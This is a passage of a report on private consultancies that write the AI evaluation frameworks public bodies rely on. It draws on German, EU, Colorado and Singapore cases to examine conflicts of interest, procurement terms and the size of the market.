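# Private consultancies as authors of the frameworks public bodies use to evaluate AI

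## What an AI evaluation framework is and who writes, applies and relies on it

An AI evaluation framework is a published set of criteria and steps for judging an AI system or the organisation that runs it. Public bodies use these frameworks to buy AI systems, regulate them, or check their own. Private auditing, consulting and testing firms often help draft the frameworks, and some also sell help in meeting the criteria, or reports stating that a client has met them.

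Germany's federal digital ministry funded a voluntary quality standard for low-risk AI, which came out in November 2025. The national academy of science and engineering, acatech, ran the project, MISSION KI, according to *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), a press release from the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists the co-authors as VDE itself, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub, and PwC Germany. PwC is one of the Big Four accounting and consulting networks, with Deloitte, EY and KPMG. PwC Germany also has a joint venture, CertifAI, which tests and certifies AI in physical products, according to a partner's profile page, PwC's *Hendrik Reese*. VDE expects public buyers to use the new criteria to compare AI products. So a firm with a stake in an AI testing company helped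 to write, at public expense, a text that public buyers may come to rely on. The partners publish all of this themselves and nothing about it is improper on its face, but describing each party's role exactly requires some specific terms.

### The terms, applied to a benefits chatbot

Suppose a city's welfare office runs a chatbot that tells residents whether they may qualify for housing benefit. The *criteria* are the individual requirements the office has to meet. One might require the chatbot to give the right answer about eligibility in at least 970 of 1,000 past cases. Another might require a named official to review every complaint about a wrong answer within five working days. The *evaluation framework* is the whole document, which contains the criteria and instructions on what evidence counts, how to score it and what is needed to pass. Whoever drafts it is the *framework author*,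 even if the document carries another organisation's name. *Evaluation* is the work of applying the framework, which here means running the 1,000 cases, pulling a sample of complaint files and checking both against the criteria.

The results of an evaluation become *assurance* only when an assessor issues a reasoned statement, for others to rely on, about whether the chatbot and the office meet the criteria. *Attestation* is assurance from an accountant working under professional standards such as ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information. Under ISAE 3000, the accountant can give "reasonable" assurance, which is a positive opinion that the office met the criteria. The accountant can also give "limited" assurance, which requires less work and states only that nothing came to light to suggest the office had failed to meet them.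 A councillor skimming the report could easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

*Certification* is a certifying body's formal decision that the chatbot or the office meets the criteria, usually with a certificate or a mark to display. *Accreditation* is official recognition that an assessor or certifying body is competent and impartial; in Britain the national accreditation body, UKAS, grants it. A resident who reads that an "accredited" body checked the chatbot therefore learns about the chatbot only indirectly. Much of this structure is still missing for AI. In November 2024 the UK had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance, according to *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

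People in the trade do not use "assurance" and "evaluation" consistently. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the accounting software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy (*A new frontier*) that her company writes "evaluation report" because "assurance" is in many cases a regulated term. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) defines assurance more broadly, as any way of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, and developers can carry it out on their own products.

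### An organisation's controls and a system's performance

The chatbot's two criteria require different work. To check the rule on complaints, an assessor reads files and interviews staff, then makes a finding about the office's controls. To check the accuracy rule, the assessor has to run the software. An office can keep perfect complaint files while its chatbot gets one answer in five wrong. A chatbot can also do well on the day of the test in an office where nobody will notice when the benefit rules change the following spring.

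Standards bodies write separate documents for organisations' processes and for AI systems. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, has published a draft of EN 18286, which covers the quality management system an organisation needs for the EU's AI Act. A draft of ISO/IEC 25059 from DIN (2025) sets out a quality model for AI systems. Two of the best-known texts, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, are about governance processes, as the Journal of Accountancy notes. The German standard covers both, with criteria on performance and robustness as well as documentation.

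Accountants have a reason to favour examining controls, because they already sell reports on them. In a System and Organization Controls (SOC) engagement, an accountant examines the controls of a company that provides outsourced services, such as a data host, and reports to the companies that depend on it. Accountants interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy expect AI assurance to look much like this. Carrie Kostelec of the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, thinks accountants are more likely to examine how a system functions at its developer, and may focus on governance at the organisation using it. If she is right, a welfare office that bought its chatbot from a vendor would mostly receive assurance about its own procedures. It would have to rely on whatever assurance the vendor had commissioned about the accuracy of the chatbot's answers.

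The evaluation a vendor commissions may also be narrow. Supkis Cheek describes a stage she calls "scope negotiation", in which the vendor works out which AI risks it wants to guard against, and that choice helps determine which criteria apply. There is a good case for this, since a tool for booking holidays and a tool for heart surgery do not need the same tests. But clean reports on two chatbots may cover quite different risks, so a public body has to read the scope paragraph before the conclusion.

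### Four roles, and who pays

Four parties matter in any such arrangement. The framework author writes the criteria. An adviser sells *readiness services*, or help preparing to meet the criteria. The assessor applies the criteria and reports the result. The relying public body (a procurement office, a regulator, or the welfare office itself) acts on that report.

A ministry or standards body usually pays for drafting the framework, or the author's employer absorbs the cost. The organisation under assessment pays the adviser, and in most markets it also chooses and pays the assessor, an arrangement known as the *client-pays model*. A procurement office that relies on a vendor's certificate has normally paid nothing for it and had no say in who issued it. When a public body commissions an assessment of its own chatbot, it both pays for the assessment and relies on it, and it may be reluctant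 to publish a bad result.

One firm can hold several of these roles. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) offers companies help with the German standard that VDE co-wrote. Its consultants run a kick-off workshop, prepare the risk analysis with the customer, take turns with the customer in working through the assessment, and help write a report of the results that the customer can show to its own buyers. VDE is therefore author and adviser, and close to being the assessor too. This doesn't break the standard's rules, because the standard is designed for self-assessment, with outside validation optional. A buyer should still read such a report as the vendor's own account, prepared with expert help. If VDE later issued an independent verdict on the same system, that would be *self-review*, which means judging work that one's own firm designed, advised on or built.

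One reason the roles merge easily is that they draw on the same text. The assessment catalogue by Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), one of the German standard's three main sources, is written both for developers who want to make an application trustworthy and for assessors who examine one. It is fair for developers to know what assessors will ask, but this also means that a team that has learned the catalogue can sell both preparation and examination with hardly any extra training. Having helped to write the text is also a selling point. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*, a page that advertises such services, lists the institute's work on the German standard among its success stories.

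Reputation probably matters a good deal to people who rely on an evaluation's result. In focus groups with 35 members of the British public, DSIT found that people deciding whether to trust a technology looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark. The sample was small, and procurement officers presumably read more closely, but a well-known auditor's name or a testing company's seal is the kind of shortcut the participants described.

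### The firms

The Big Four have professional standards, licensed staff and long client lists. PwC CEE, the network's arm in central and eastern Europe, sells an "Assurance for AI" service that includes an independent view of a system's robustness and fairness, a review of governance and controls, and guidance on how the client's procedures compare with leading practice. That guidance is close to advice, though PwC CEE lists it alongside the independent view. EY has developed an in-house framework for what its auditors should do when an audit client uses AI. The Journal of Accountancy argues that accountants are well placed to evaluate AI because their standards require objectivity, but its authority on this point is limited because it is the profession's own magazine.

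Technology consultancies such as Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, CGI and IBM build and run government computer systems, so they risk self-review when asked to evaluate a system they may have supplied. They are also very large suppliers. In a 2025 memo obtained by FedScoop, the acting head of the US General Services Administration (GSA) called for agencies to end contracts with the ten highest-paid consulting firms, which the GSA expected to earn $65 billion in fees in 2025 and beyond. The list includes all four firms in some form, as well as Deloitte.

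Specialist AI evaluators are mostly small companies whose main business is assessing AI or selling tools to do it. They have fewer other interests at stake, but there is also less basis for trusting them. techUK, the British technology trade association, says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that people in this line of work have no professional body to set standards and no agreed framework of competencies.

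Testing and inspection companies come to AI from boilers, cars and electrical goods, where private certification is long established. The inspection group SGS now owns CertX, a Swiss university spin-off that certifies AI, and expects it to strengthen the lead SGS claims in AI certification, according to SGS's *CertX selected for the EU's EUR 7.3 million RobustifAI project* (2025). TÜV SÜD has developed its own test mark for low-risk AI, first for uses such as the software in automatic sliding doors and driverless warehouse vehicles. The mark largely overlaps with the publicly funded German standard, so a German company with a low-risk product can already choose between them.

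### How much money is involved

Britain has the best official figures on AI assurance. DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied it in 2024, with 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of what the firms produced minus what they bought to produce it). The 2025 roadmap repeats the number of firms and the gross value added, and techUK later used the 2024 estimate too, so neither is a new measurement.

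Only 84 of the 524 were specialised assurance companies, up from 17 in a 2023 government study, and they accounted for about £0.36 billion. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms, probably including the big consultancies, and 33 were organisations that use AI and do the assurance work in-house. The services counted include consulting and training as well as technical testing tools. A good part of the £1.01 billion is therefore advice or developers' own work, and DSIT concedes that third-party assurance firms are a relatively small part of the market.

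The 2024 study forecast that the UK's AI assurance market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035, assuming that growth continued at roughly the pace of the previous five years. The 2025 roadmap gives a figure of more than £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption fall away, which is as much an ambition as a forecast. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, an Alan Turing Institute paper (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026), found that a range of factors still limited both supply and demand in that sector.

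Consultancies' general work for government is a far bigger business and harder to measure. *Lessons learned* (2025), by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, gives a Treasury estimate of £1.36 billion for central government in 2022-23. Members of Parliament have cited other sources with figures as high as £2.23 billion, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government will struggle to meet pledge to cut consultancy spending* (2026). *Why Labour can't kick Whitehall's consultancy habit* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that the data company Tussell counts £3.7 billion of management consultancy across the whole public sector in 2024/25. *Government spending on consulting grows to record £3.7 billion* puts central government's part of that at £1.9 billion. The government told Ward-Brennan that it had cut consultancy spending by over £600 million that year, to a five-year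 low. Tussell and the government could both be reporting their own data honestly, because departments classify the same work differently and a single contract can combine advice with routine services and temporary staff.

The Big Four won over £1.5 billion of British public contracts between January and mid-October 2026, against £1.04 billion in all of 2025, according to Tussell figures reported in *Big Four scoop £1.5bn in government contracts despite Labour's pledge* (Ward-Brennan, 2026). Deloitte won £650 million, KPMG over £413 million, EY £260 million and PwC over £211 million. The government may pay out these contracts over several years, so the totals cannot be compared with annual spending. The largest contract, worth £456 million, went to KPMG and EY for training civil servants, and much of Deloitte's share was computing work for the Home Office.

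US federal spending on management advisory services is larger, but contracts fell by 19% in the 2025 fiscal year, to $26 billion at civilian agencies and $24 billion at the Defense Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Consultants Hurt as Civilian Agencies Lower Annual Spending* (2026).

None of these totals shows spending on writing evaluation frameworks separately, and it is probably a tiny fraction of any of them. A drafting contract worth a small fraction of a £200 million data contract can still shape what hundreds of other organisations have to prove. The National Audit Office found that the British government collects data on what it spends on consultants but not on how it uses them, so the spending figures cannot show how many public frameworks consultancies drafted. That evidence has to come from individual contracts and the frameworks' acknowledgements pages.

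## Contracts in which a private firm drafts the public criteria

Germany's national cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), hires outside firms to draft criteria for testing AI. BSI explains on its website that auditors need suitable criteria, methods and tools before anyone can issue a security certificate for an AI system. Its Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence coordinates their development. An early result was AIC4, a catalogue that providers, auditors and customers of AI cloud services use, according to BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*. In 2023, under project 587 (AICRIV), BSI tendered contracts for industry-specific criteria, one for finance and one for agriculture.

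### The tender for the finance criteria

BSI invited bids for the finance contract in October 2023. According to BSI's notice in the EU's procurement journal, *Projekt 587 TP 1* (2023), the contractor would draw up criteria and methods for testing against them, then try both out on suitable examples of AI in finance. The contractor would also look for software tools that could test financial algorithms. BSI wanted to learn how far such systems could be tested at the time and what problems arose in applying criteria to them, and it wanted proposals for improvement.

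The firm that wrote the criteria would therefore also run the trial of them. This makes sense, because people who have tried to apply a vague criterion to a real credit model know best how to rewrite it. It is also a mild form of self-review, since a bad result would reflect poorly on the firm's own draft.

Any firm could bid. BSI gave bidders about a month, set the contract at 22 months with no renewal, and said price would not be the only consideration. To qualify, a bidder had to show at least one project from the previous three years in each of three fields: complex technical systems in finance, the use of AI in finance, and the security of AI systems. For each project, it had to name the client, dates and contract value. Firms could combine their references in a joint bid or use a subcontractor's.

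A firm that met the first two conditions had very likely worked for banks or insurers, or for companies that supply them. BSI had good reason to ask for this, as few people learn how a bank runs its fraud detection without having a bank as a client. But the entry conditions favoured firms with commercial ties to the organisations the criteria would cover. The only tie BSI asked bidders to rule out in the notice was to Russia, under EU sanctions. It left the conditions for carrying out the work to the tender documents, where any terms on conflicts of interest or ownership of the text would belong.

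BSI did not state a price in its notice for the finance contract, but the agriculture contract gives an idea of the cost. The IT company adesso won that contract in August 2023 for €599,510 before tax, according to BSI's *Projekt 587 Teilprojekt 2* (2023). Three firms bid, none of which was small or medium-sized or from another EU country, and price and quality each counted for half the score. BSI described the two jobs in nearly the same words, so the finance criteria probably cost a similar amount, or somewhat more because of the extra work on testing tools.

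### The catalogue that came out of it

BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, published on 2 June 2025, contains criteria, suggested test methods and tools, and a process for applying them. BSI had it written in English because it is meant to help banks and insurers across the EU implement the AI Act. A contract from one national agency could therefore influence how banks in other EU countries test their software.

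*Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, a page on the website of the consultancy d-fine, describes a catalogue of almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including robustness, fairness, data quality and governance. Each criterion comes with requirements for the evaluation, suitable test methods, possible tools and references to existing rules. An accompanying study explains how the project developed the criteria from real uses of AI in finance and how it checked them.

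On its page for the catalogue, BSI names no outside author and mentions no public consultation on a draft. d-fine offers readers an expert to contact but does not claim to have written any of the text. *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, a short industry summary by another consultancy, iason, credits the catalogue to BSI. A bank's compliance officer could read all three and still not know which firm BSI had hired or what BSI had changed. Identifying the changes would require both the contractor's draft and the finished catalogue.

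The catalogue has little force of its own. Nicole Trebel, a consultant at the German security firm usd, points out in the firm's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025) that BSI presents meeting the criteria as only a "possible contribution" to complying with the AI Act. Trebel adds that the catalogue sets no specific methods or thresholds, presumably meaning that it prescribes no methods, since BSI does suggest some. The missing thresholds matter more, because if a criterion asks a bank to test how well its fraud detector works on manipulated data without setting a threshold, the tester has to decide how many missed frauds are too many. The contractor that ran the trial has seen how real systems perform, so it has a better basis for that decision than a competitor that has only read the catalogue.

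Even so, the competitor usd published an article on the criteria in August 2025, less than twelve weeks after the catalogue came out. In it, a usd auditor recommended audits against the criteria and reported that such audits were already under way in the financial sector. The firm offered help with implementation, auditing and technical tests. It also told readers that they would need extensive expertise, possibly from outside. Because usd sells such expertise, it has a commercial interest in this advice.

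### Support contractors for the EU's code of practice

The European Commission used consultants differently for its code of practice on general-purpose AI, meaning models with many uses, such as those behind ChatGPT. The AI Act provides for this code, which spells out what the companies that build these models have to do. In 2024 the Commission's new AI Office invited model providers, businesses that build on their models, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics to take part (European AI Office, *Call for Expression of Interest*, 2024). That July, Bertuzzi reported in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* (2024) that external consultants would manage the drafting process.

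*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) identifies the consultants on the EU's AI Code as the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). The Commission gave the drafting to thirteen appointed experts. People who dealt with the consultants told two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, that the consultants handled communications, collected questions to prepare for meetings, and reviewed or summarised the written comments that fed into the drafting (Corporate Europe Observatory, *Coded for Privileged Access*). On this evidence, none of the three wrote the code.

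Summarising can still affect a text. The AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations to the process, and thirteen experts could hardly have read every submission closely. If a summary reduces a publisher's four-page objection to one line and gives a model provider's objection a paragraph, the experts may never notice the imbalance. Outsiders cannot easily check whether this happened. When the campaign groups asked Wavestone which tasks it had carried out, it replied that it had to respect its customers' privacy, although the customer here was a public authority.

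All three contractors had ties to companies that the code would cover. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working for the AI Office. According to earlier reports, Wavestone advised companies on complying with the AI Act but had no model providers as clients. Both accounts could be accurate, since a firm can earn money from installing Microsoft's products without having Microsoft as a client, though it would still have reason to want those products to sell. Accenture bought Intellera in April 2024 and describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. CEPS's corporate members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year for access to its task forces and a say in its research priorities.

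The campaign groups also show that the code became weaker. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the drafters to take large-scale illegal discrimination off the list of risks that providers must check for, and the third draft moved it to a list of risks for potential consideration. Nothing in the report links this change to the consultants, however. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups, a much more direct route to the text. (The Commission later denied that technology companies had better access than others, as Kroet reports.)

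The finished code is voluntary. The Commission told Andrews that companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty (*European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The law firm Crowell & Moring cautions that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*). Even so, the code matters more in practice than a catalogue like BSI's because signing it eases a company's dealings with its regulator.

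### The dispute over what counts as a conflict

In June 2025 the two campaign groups challenged the contract before the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected any consultancy with a commercial interest in the rules. They had a precedent from 2020, when the Ombudsman concluded that the Commission should have been more careful before hiring the asset manager BlackRock to study how bank supervisors should take account of environmental and social factors, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*. The EU has since changed its procurement law to require the Commission to exclude bidders with professional conflicts of interest, as the European Ombudsman notes in *Ethics standards in the EU administration*.

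The law requires the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interest "can affect or risk" its capacity to work impartially. This wording helps the campaigners, who need to show only a risk of bias, not actual bias. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they interviewed, was more cautious. He thought the Commission has wide discretion and that ties to technology firms are not automatically a conflict, though he found the arrangement politically problematic. He also wanted to know whether the contractors had declared their ties, and whether the Commission had accepted or checked those declarations.

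The European Commission first relied on self-reporting, asking contractors in its request for bids to indicate whether they had a conflict of interest. A firm that regards a Microsoft partnership as ordinary business could answer no in good faith. The Commission's *Tender Specifications* (2025) for a later contract, covering chatbots that explain the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, include a form on which bidders declare that they have no professional conflicting interest. A signed declaration is easier to enforce, but the bidder still decides what counts as a conflict. If bidders had to list every client and partner that the planned text would regulate, the Commission could make that judgment itself.

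### A consultant to Colorado's insurance regulator

In Colorado the resulting text is binding. A 2021 state law forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly on grounds such as race, sex or disability, including through outside consumer data or predictive models (Colorado General Assembly, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*, 2021). The legislature left the details to the state's insurance commissioner, whose rules must require a company officer to confirm that the insurer runs a risk management framework, and must give insurers a reasonable time to remedy a discriminatory model (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 21-169*, 2021). The rules must also let insurers use data sources and models that the regulator has already assessed and cleared.

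The Colorado Division of Insurance announced in April 2022 that Cathy O'Neil and her firm ORCAA would help it implement the law (*Division of Insurance Partners with ORCAA to Protect Colorado Insurance Consumers*, 2022). O'Neil is a data scientist best known for *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a 2016 book about the harm algorithms do. The announcement describes a supporting role, and the draft rules that followed came out under the regulator's name, so calling ORCAA their author would go too far. Government Technology reported that the regulator issued a draft rule on the governance of algorithms and models in February 2023. A rule on governance and risk management for life insurers took effect that November, according to the actuarial consultancy Milliman. When Milliman wrote, the regulator had proposed a method for statistically testing models but had not finalized it.

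The Colorado Division of Insurance was open about whom it had hired. Its press release mentions earlier work by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) with the Illinois Attorney General, Consumer Reports, Airbnb and the City of Amsterdam. None of them is an insurer, so these ties are less concerning than the European contractors' links to model providers. The greater risk is of later conflicts, because a Colorado insurer worried about a bias test would have an obvious reason to call the firm that had advised on it. The clause on cleared models adds to this risk. A vendor can offer a model the regulator has approved to every life insurer in the state, so advice on how to pass the assessment would be worth a good deal to the vendor.

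Mistakes also do more harm when a text is binding. A bank can skip one of BSI's criteria if it finds it useless, but a Colorado insurer has to satisfy the state's rule even if the rule is poorly designed. A test that misses discrimination could leave customers paying too much while the insurer has proof that it complied.

### Why the agencies hire outside firms

BSI's entry conditions show most clearly what an agency hopes to buy. BSI required staff who understood finance, AI and attacks on AI systems, as well as equipment to run tests, and the winner had to name its staff and their qualifications. An agency that needs these skills for 22 months may find it hard to justify permanent posts. The European AI Office was also short of time. It was new in 2024, and the AI Act set a May 2025 deadline for a code that hundreds of organisations wanted to discuss.

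Agencies also argue that they still make the decision when they hire help. In its *Answer to a written question* (2021), the European Commission told the European Parliament that contractors work under the supervision of its staff and that it alone makes the final policy choices. This is a fair defence of the code of practice, where the contractors mostly organised other people's contributions. It is less convincing when an agency buys a draft because it lacks the expertise to write one, since that lack of expertise also makes it harder to spot a criterion that favours the drafting firm's clients or products.

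### Contract terms that give the author an advantage

A firm that drafts a framework learns what it will require before anyone else does. How much this helps the firm depends on what the agency publishes and when. If BSI's contractor had advised banks during the drafting, it could have told them, a year before their competitors knew, which records to start keeping. A confidentiality clause is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the firm also separates its drafting team from its sales staff. In Australia, a PwC partner who was advising the government on tax law passed confidential plans to colleagues, who used them to win clients. Publishing drafts early is a simpler remedy because it leaves less to leak. usd's quick start suggests that once a text is public, any competent firm can sell services around it.

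For a set period, a ban on follow-on work stops the firm that drafted the criteria from selling readiness services or assessments based on them. The ban also affects who wins the drafting contract. Suppose two firms compete under rules that give up to 50 points for quality and 50 for price. The lowest bid gets all 50 price points, and higher bids get proportionally fewer. Firm A scores 45 for quality and firm B scores 38. If both bid €600,000, A wins by 95 points to 88. But if B expects to earn €200,000 in profit from advising banks on the finished criteria, it can drop its price to €450,000. A's price score then falls to 37.5, and B wins by 88 to 82.5 with the weaker proposal. Under a ban, B could not count on that later profit and would have no reason to bid so low.

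Members of the European Parliament had a similar concern in the BlackRock case. BlackRock bid €280,000, well below the other offers, and one member argued that it would have done the study for free to influence policy, according to Agence Europe. The low bid does not prove this motive, since the firm may have been efficient or keen to enter a new field. Barring the author from advising the whole financial sector for two years could also deter the firms that know the sector best from bidding, and bidders may already be scarce, since the agriculture contract drew only three bids.

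Contracts also settle who owns what the firm produces. An agency that owns the text can publish it free of charge and hire someone else to revise it, but if the contractor keeps the copyright, the agency may have to return to the same firm for every new edition. The agency can own the text without owning the test scripts, data and notes from a trial, which may be worth more. A firm that keeps these materials can offer a bank a ready-made test on the day the criteria appear, while its competitors are still writing theirs. An agency that pays for a trial can require the contractor to hand the materials over, and can publish any that contain no client secrets.

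Readers who know which firm drafted the criteria can check them for bias. BSI's catalogue, for example, lists possible tools for each criterion, and a reader who knew which firm wrote it could check whether that firm sold any of them. In the EU, the award notice for the agriculture project names adesso, but a reader who has only the published criteria may not know the notice exists. The partners behind the German quality standard for low-risk AI named themselves, and some of them now use that credit to sell services. Naming the firm therefore gives it free publicity as well as exposing it to scrutiny. An unnamed firm can still tell prospective clients privately that it wrote the criteria, unless the contract forbids it.

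## Methods written in consortia, secondments and standards committees

Firms also help write public criteria without winning a contract like BSI's. They join publicly funded consortia, work in groups that a regulator convenes, put their names on guidelines alongside a government's, or send staff to standards committees. Several organisations then share the authorship, and the firms often pay for their own time, which makes it harder for an outsider to work out who wrote a particular requirement and what the writer hoped to gain.

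### Germany's publicly funded consortium

The German digital ministry gave the academy acatech €32.5 million for MISSION KI, which ran from May 2023 to December 2025. According to acatech, the project had three parts: linking data from different industries, developing trustworthy AI, and helping AI start-ups grow. The quality standard for low-risk AI belonged to the second part, whose budget also had to cover centres where companies could get help with testing and the public could see exhibits.

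MISSION KI did involve a drafting contract. In October 2023 acatech published an open tender, *Unterstützung bei der Entwicklung und Erprobung von KI-Prüfansätzen sowie eines KI-Qualitätslabels* (2023), for a quality label reflecting German and European values and for the test methods behind it. Bidders needed average sales of at least €3 million a year and a recent project in each of three fields: writing quality criteria for AI, building tools to test it, and designing seals or labels. Probably few organisations had done all three by 2023, and partners in a joint bid could combine their sales, so a consultancy, a testing company and a standards body had good reason to bid together.

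As in BSI's finance tender, bidders had to rule out ties to Russia. They also had to declare that none of the exclusion grounds in German competition law applied to them. Those grounds include criminal convictions, unpaid taxes and conflicts of interest in the award procedure, but not a bidder's plans to sell services related to the label later.

acatech moved the deadline for bids to 6 November. Eighteen days after that, it announced that six organisations would develop the standard: the five that VDE later listed as co-authors, and PwC's joint venture CertifAI. In its German press release, acatech called the six an *Angebotspartnerschaft*, or bidding partnership. The English version has only "partnership", which loses the hint that they had bid for the work. The wording and the dates make it very likely that the six won the tender. The contact address for bidders was at KPMG Law, so a law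 firm linked to one of the Big Four apparently helped run a competition that a group including another of them won.

The tender notice gives no contract value, and the announcements do not break down the money by partner. The €32.5 million also paid for data projects and a fellowship for company founders, so it cannot be used to estimate PwC's share. Taxpayers therefore cannot find out what PwC received for its part in a national quality standard, although they can find out to the euro what adesso received for BSI's agriculture criteria.

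The partners described their roles only broadly. In VDE's *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence* (2023), VDE offered its knowledge of standards and AI ethics, and the AI Quality & Testing Hub offered practical experience of testing. Fraunhofer IAIS calls itself a scientific partner. Hendrik Reese had the title of project lead at PwC Germany, and he is the only person from the six partners in acatech's photograph of the announcement, where he stands in a row with the minister. PwC may have led the consortium, though the title could refer only to PwC's share of the work. CertifAI's role is even less clear, because VDE left it off the final list while Fraunhofer IAIS still includes it.

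Other companies had influenced the text before the consortium existed. According to the OECD entry, the criteria draw mainly on three earlier documents: the Fraunhofer IAIS assessment catalogue, BSI's AIC4 catalogue and VDE SPEC 90012. Two of the three came from members of the consortium. VDE developed its specification with Bosch, SAP, BASF, Siemens and TÜV SÜD, a group that included big industrial companies with their own AI products to sell. Siemens and SAP are not among the six names on the finished standard. Reusing the earlier documents was sensible, because they were free to use and starting again would have cost more.

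In acatech's 2023 announcement, the partners promised a voluntary seal. In 2025 they instead presented a standard that companies use to rate their own systems, and an online portal to help them do so. VDE's launch announcement mentions a test report at the end of the process but no seal. A national seal would have needed somebody to decide which products could carry it and to withdraw it from products that got worse. Self-assessment avoids that expense, which suits the start-ups the standard is meant for. It also leaves private firms to award seals, including the AI Quality & Testing Hub, a co-author of the standard that audits AI systems and offers companies a seal of quality. The partners did release the assessment software as open source, so competitors can use it for free.

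### Singapore's consortia of banks and suppliers

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published 14 principles for the use of AI in finance in 2018. They cover fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, as the law firm Linklaters explains, and people in the industry call them FEAT. Because principles like these do not tell a bank how to check a credit model, MAS announced through PR Newswire in 2019 that it had set up Veritas, a consortium of companies that would write the methods.

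Small teams wrote the first drafts. The financial technology news site Finextra reported that the Singaporean bank UOB and the software company Element AI would write the fairness metrics for credit scoring. HSBC would work with IAG Firemark Labs, part of an Australian insurance group, and the research organisation Gradient Institute to write the metrics for customer marketing.

The same model can show a gap between men and women on one metric and none on another. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a loan, and the bank's model approves 600 of the men and 450 of the women. A metric that compares approval rates shows a gap of 15 percentage points. Now suppose that 600 of the men and 450 of the women would have repaid, and that the model approved 540 of those men and 405 of those women. A metric that compares approval rates only among people who would have repaid shows no gap, because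 both rates are 90%. Statisticians can defend either metric. A bank that helps write the method has an interest in which one becomes normal, and it knows better than anyone which one it could calculate from its own records.

In February 2022 the Veritas consortium, which then had 27 members, published five white papers with methods for all four FEAT topics. The revised fairness method helps each institution define the fairness objectives of its own system, according to the MAS announcement carried by Mondo Visione, a markets news service. The method does not impose one answer, so the bank using it makes the most important judgment itself. An assessor who follows the method can confirm that a bank met its own objective, which is a weaker finding than that the bank treated people fairly.

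Fewer organisations wrote the text than the consortium's membership suggests. Accenture was in a core team that developed the three key methodologies, while the wider consortium gave regular feedback. Accenture was also a main developer of the second version of the accompanying software, along with Bank of China and others, according to FST's *New finserv toolkit to foster responsible AI use*. By then the consortium had 31 members. Accenture says that it and MAS advise financial institutions that are adopting the methods, and use what they learn to improve them. This probably makes the methods better, but it also introduces Accenture, alongside the regulator, to institutions that may later want to hire a consultancy.

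A second project, MindForge, dealt with generative AI. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Project MindForge* lists the members of the project's first phase as six banks, the Association of Banks in Singapore, MAS, Accenture, Google Cloud and Microsoft. They wrote a risk framework and a list of the technical components a bank needs to run generative AI. The list is "platform-agnostic", meaning it does not depend on one supplier's products, but it still helps Google and Microsoft, which sell many of the components.

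MindForge's second phase brought in insurers and asset managers and ended in March 2026 with a toolkit for managing AI risk. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) counts 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners in the consortium. According to Linklaters, the consortium's handbook for executives was meant to help institutions follow new MAS guidelines on AI risk, which were still only a proposal.

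Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* shows that MAS closed its public consultation on the guidelines on 31 January 2026, published the toolkit on 20 March, and issued the final guidelines on 7 October. Unusually, the industry finished its advice on meeting the rules more than six months before the regulator finished the rules. This may have improved both texts, because MAS could see what banks found workable before finalising the guidelines. It could also have made MAS reluctant to demand anything that 24 leading firms had not already planned to do. Telling which happened would require comparing the draft guidelines, the toolkit and the final guidelines clause by clause.

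The guidelines apply to every financial institution in Singapore, including those that had no seat in the consortium. MAS lets firms tailor their approach to their own risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). This should help small insurers, which might otherwise feel obliged to copy procedures that banks with entire risk-management departments designed for themselves. The requirements on oversight and risk management start in October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle start a year later. This gives small firms some time to prepare, and consultancies can sell them help in meeting both deadlines.

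MAS is now doing much the same for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July, Lim (2026) reported in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* that MAS was working with the industry on a framework for them. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS plans to consult the sector in 2027 about what further guidance on agents would be useful. The companies in the project may have already chosen the terms by the time others respond to that consultation.

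### Secondment and shared branding

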